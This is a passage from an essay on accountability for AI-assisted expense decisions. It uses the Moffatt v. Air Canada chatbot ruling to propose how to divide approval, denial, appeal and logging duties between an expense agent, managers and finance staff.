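*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is useful for understanding the payer's liability. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website said that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within a week. The airline denied the refund because another page on its website, which the chatbot had linked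 to, ruled out applications after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus C$161.14 in interest and fees.

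Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court, but considers the case a helpful reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. Air Canada also weakened its defence by failing to produce the contract terms it relied on. In this case, people denied money that software had promised, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens when software makes the denial.

The case most closely resembles the engineer's situation if her employer's policy assistant tells her that a late checkout is covered, and finance then denies her claim under a hidden rule. She would have relied on one of her employer's systems and lost money because of another. A tribunal could fairly ask why she should have doubted the assistant.

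The engineer has no contract with the vendor, so claiming from it would be harder. She would normally claim from her employer, which might then try to recover the money from the vendor. Nguyen and colleagues note that the companies that develop and deploy AI can agree in their contracts how to share such losses. They describe a 2026 Colorado law that divides fault between developers and deployers of automated decision tools, but it applies only to certain discrimination cases. In Europe, the SCHUFA ruling suggests a vendor could have duties of its own if the employer relies heavily on its score.

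Individual reviewers should rarely have to pay for their mistakes. A finance officer who owed $40 for every wrongful denial would approve almost everything, and one who had to pay for wrongful approvals would deny too much. A reviewer should still have to explain what he read and why he decided as he did. If he had time to open a claim's receipt and didn't, his manager should take it up with him. If he had ten seconds for each claim, whoever set his workload has more to explain than he does.

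Liability also comes late, as it did for Moffatt, who waited about 15 months for C$812.02. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) accepts that liability makes organisations more careful, but argues that they must build accountability into a system before it acts. For an expense agent, that means deciding what it may do and who handles everything else.

### A worked allocation

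Suppose the engineer's employer receives 1,000 expense claims a month and its agent flags 20. The employer could divide the work like this:

| Step | Who does it | Time limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a clear claim | The agent up to $500, the manager above that | One working day | Common practice; the amount is a judgment |
| Approve a flagged claim | The manager, within his usual limit | Three working days | Judgment |
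| Deny all or part of a claim | A finance officer, after asking the employee | Ten working days, then the employer pays | Some evidence on what helps reviewers; the limit is a judgment |
| Decide an appeal | A reviewer outside finance and the employee's department | 180 days to appeal, ten working days to answer | Adapted from the federal rules on health plans |
| Change a rule or threshold | A named owner and a second approver | Employees get notice first | COSO's guidance and judgment |
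| Hear a complaint about a rule | The joint committee | Its next quarterly meeting | Judgment |

The agent may ask once for a missing document, but it may not delete a claim or hold it. If the engineer replies that her hotel won't issue an itemised receipt, a person has to decide the claim on the evidence she has. An investigation into a suspected fake receipt can take longer than ten days if the employer tells her about it.

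The finance officer should read the receipt, the policy and her note, and record a provisional answer before seeing the agent's recommendation. That last step has the best experimental support, while the duty to ask her first rests on judgment. If the finance officer still denies the $40, the notice could read:

> We paid $140 of your $180 hotel claim on May 12. We did not pay $40 for the late checkout, because section 4 of the travel policy (March 1 version) excludes optional extras. You told us the client had moved the meeting, but we think you could have worked in the client's lobby. Software flagged this charge, and Ruth Dale in finance read your receipt and note and made the decision. If you disagree, you can reply to this message by November 8. Someone outside finance and your department will review the claim from scratch and answer within ten working days.

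The engineer can now see what the dispute is about. If the client's lobby was closed for building work, she can reply in one sentence.

The log should keep the engineer's documents as she submitted them, the policy and model versions, the passages the agent used, and its recommendation. It should also keep the finance officer's provisional and final answers, and record when he opened the receipt and when he decided. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable and that organisations should rely on records the system makes at the time. If the engineer appeals in August, the reviewer should look at what the agent had in May rather than ask it for a new explanation. Ramp's log already covers several of these items, but customers can't see which policy file they originally uploaded for the agent, so an employer should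 keep its own dated copies of the policy.

Ramp's policy dashboard reports how often reviewers accept the agent's approval recommendations, how often they agree with it overall, and what share of repayment requests employees have repaid. These figures help a finance director, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. The rule owner should also get a monthly count of denials, overrides and successful appeals for each passage of the policy, because a cluster of them under "optional extras" would suggest that the phrase needs rewriting. The joint committee should see quarterly totals, without names, for denials, partial payments, returned claims and late answers, along with every change to the rules. The board's audit committee should get the yearly rate of wrongful denials, measured by a blind recheck, and employees should get a short version of the same figures.

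This would not take much work. Suppose managers spend ten minutes on each of the 20 flagged claims and approve eight, and finance spends 20 minutes on each of the other 12. With two one-hour appeals, the work takes nine hours and 20 minutes a month. At $48 an hour that costs $448, or about 45 cents for each claim the employer receives. If finance denies nine claims a month, the employer can recheck all 108 denials each year.

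A firm with a single finance manager can't separate the roles this way, but it could still pay an outside accountant for an hour whenever someone appeals.
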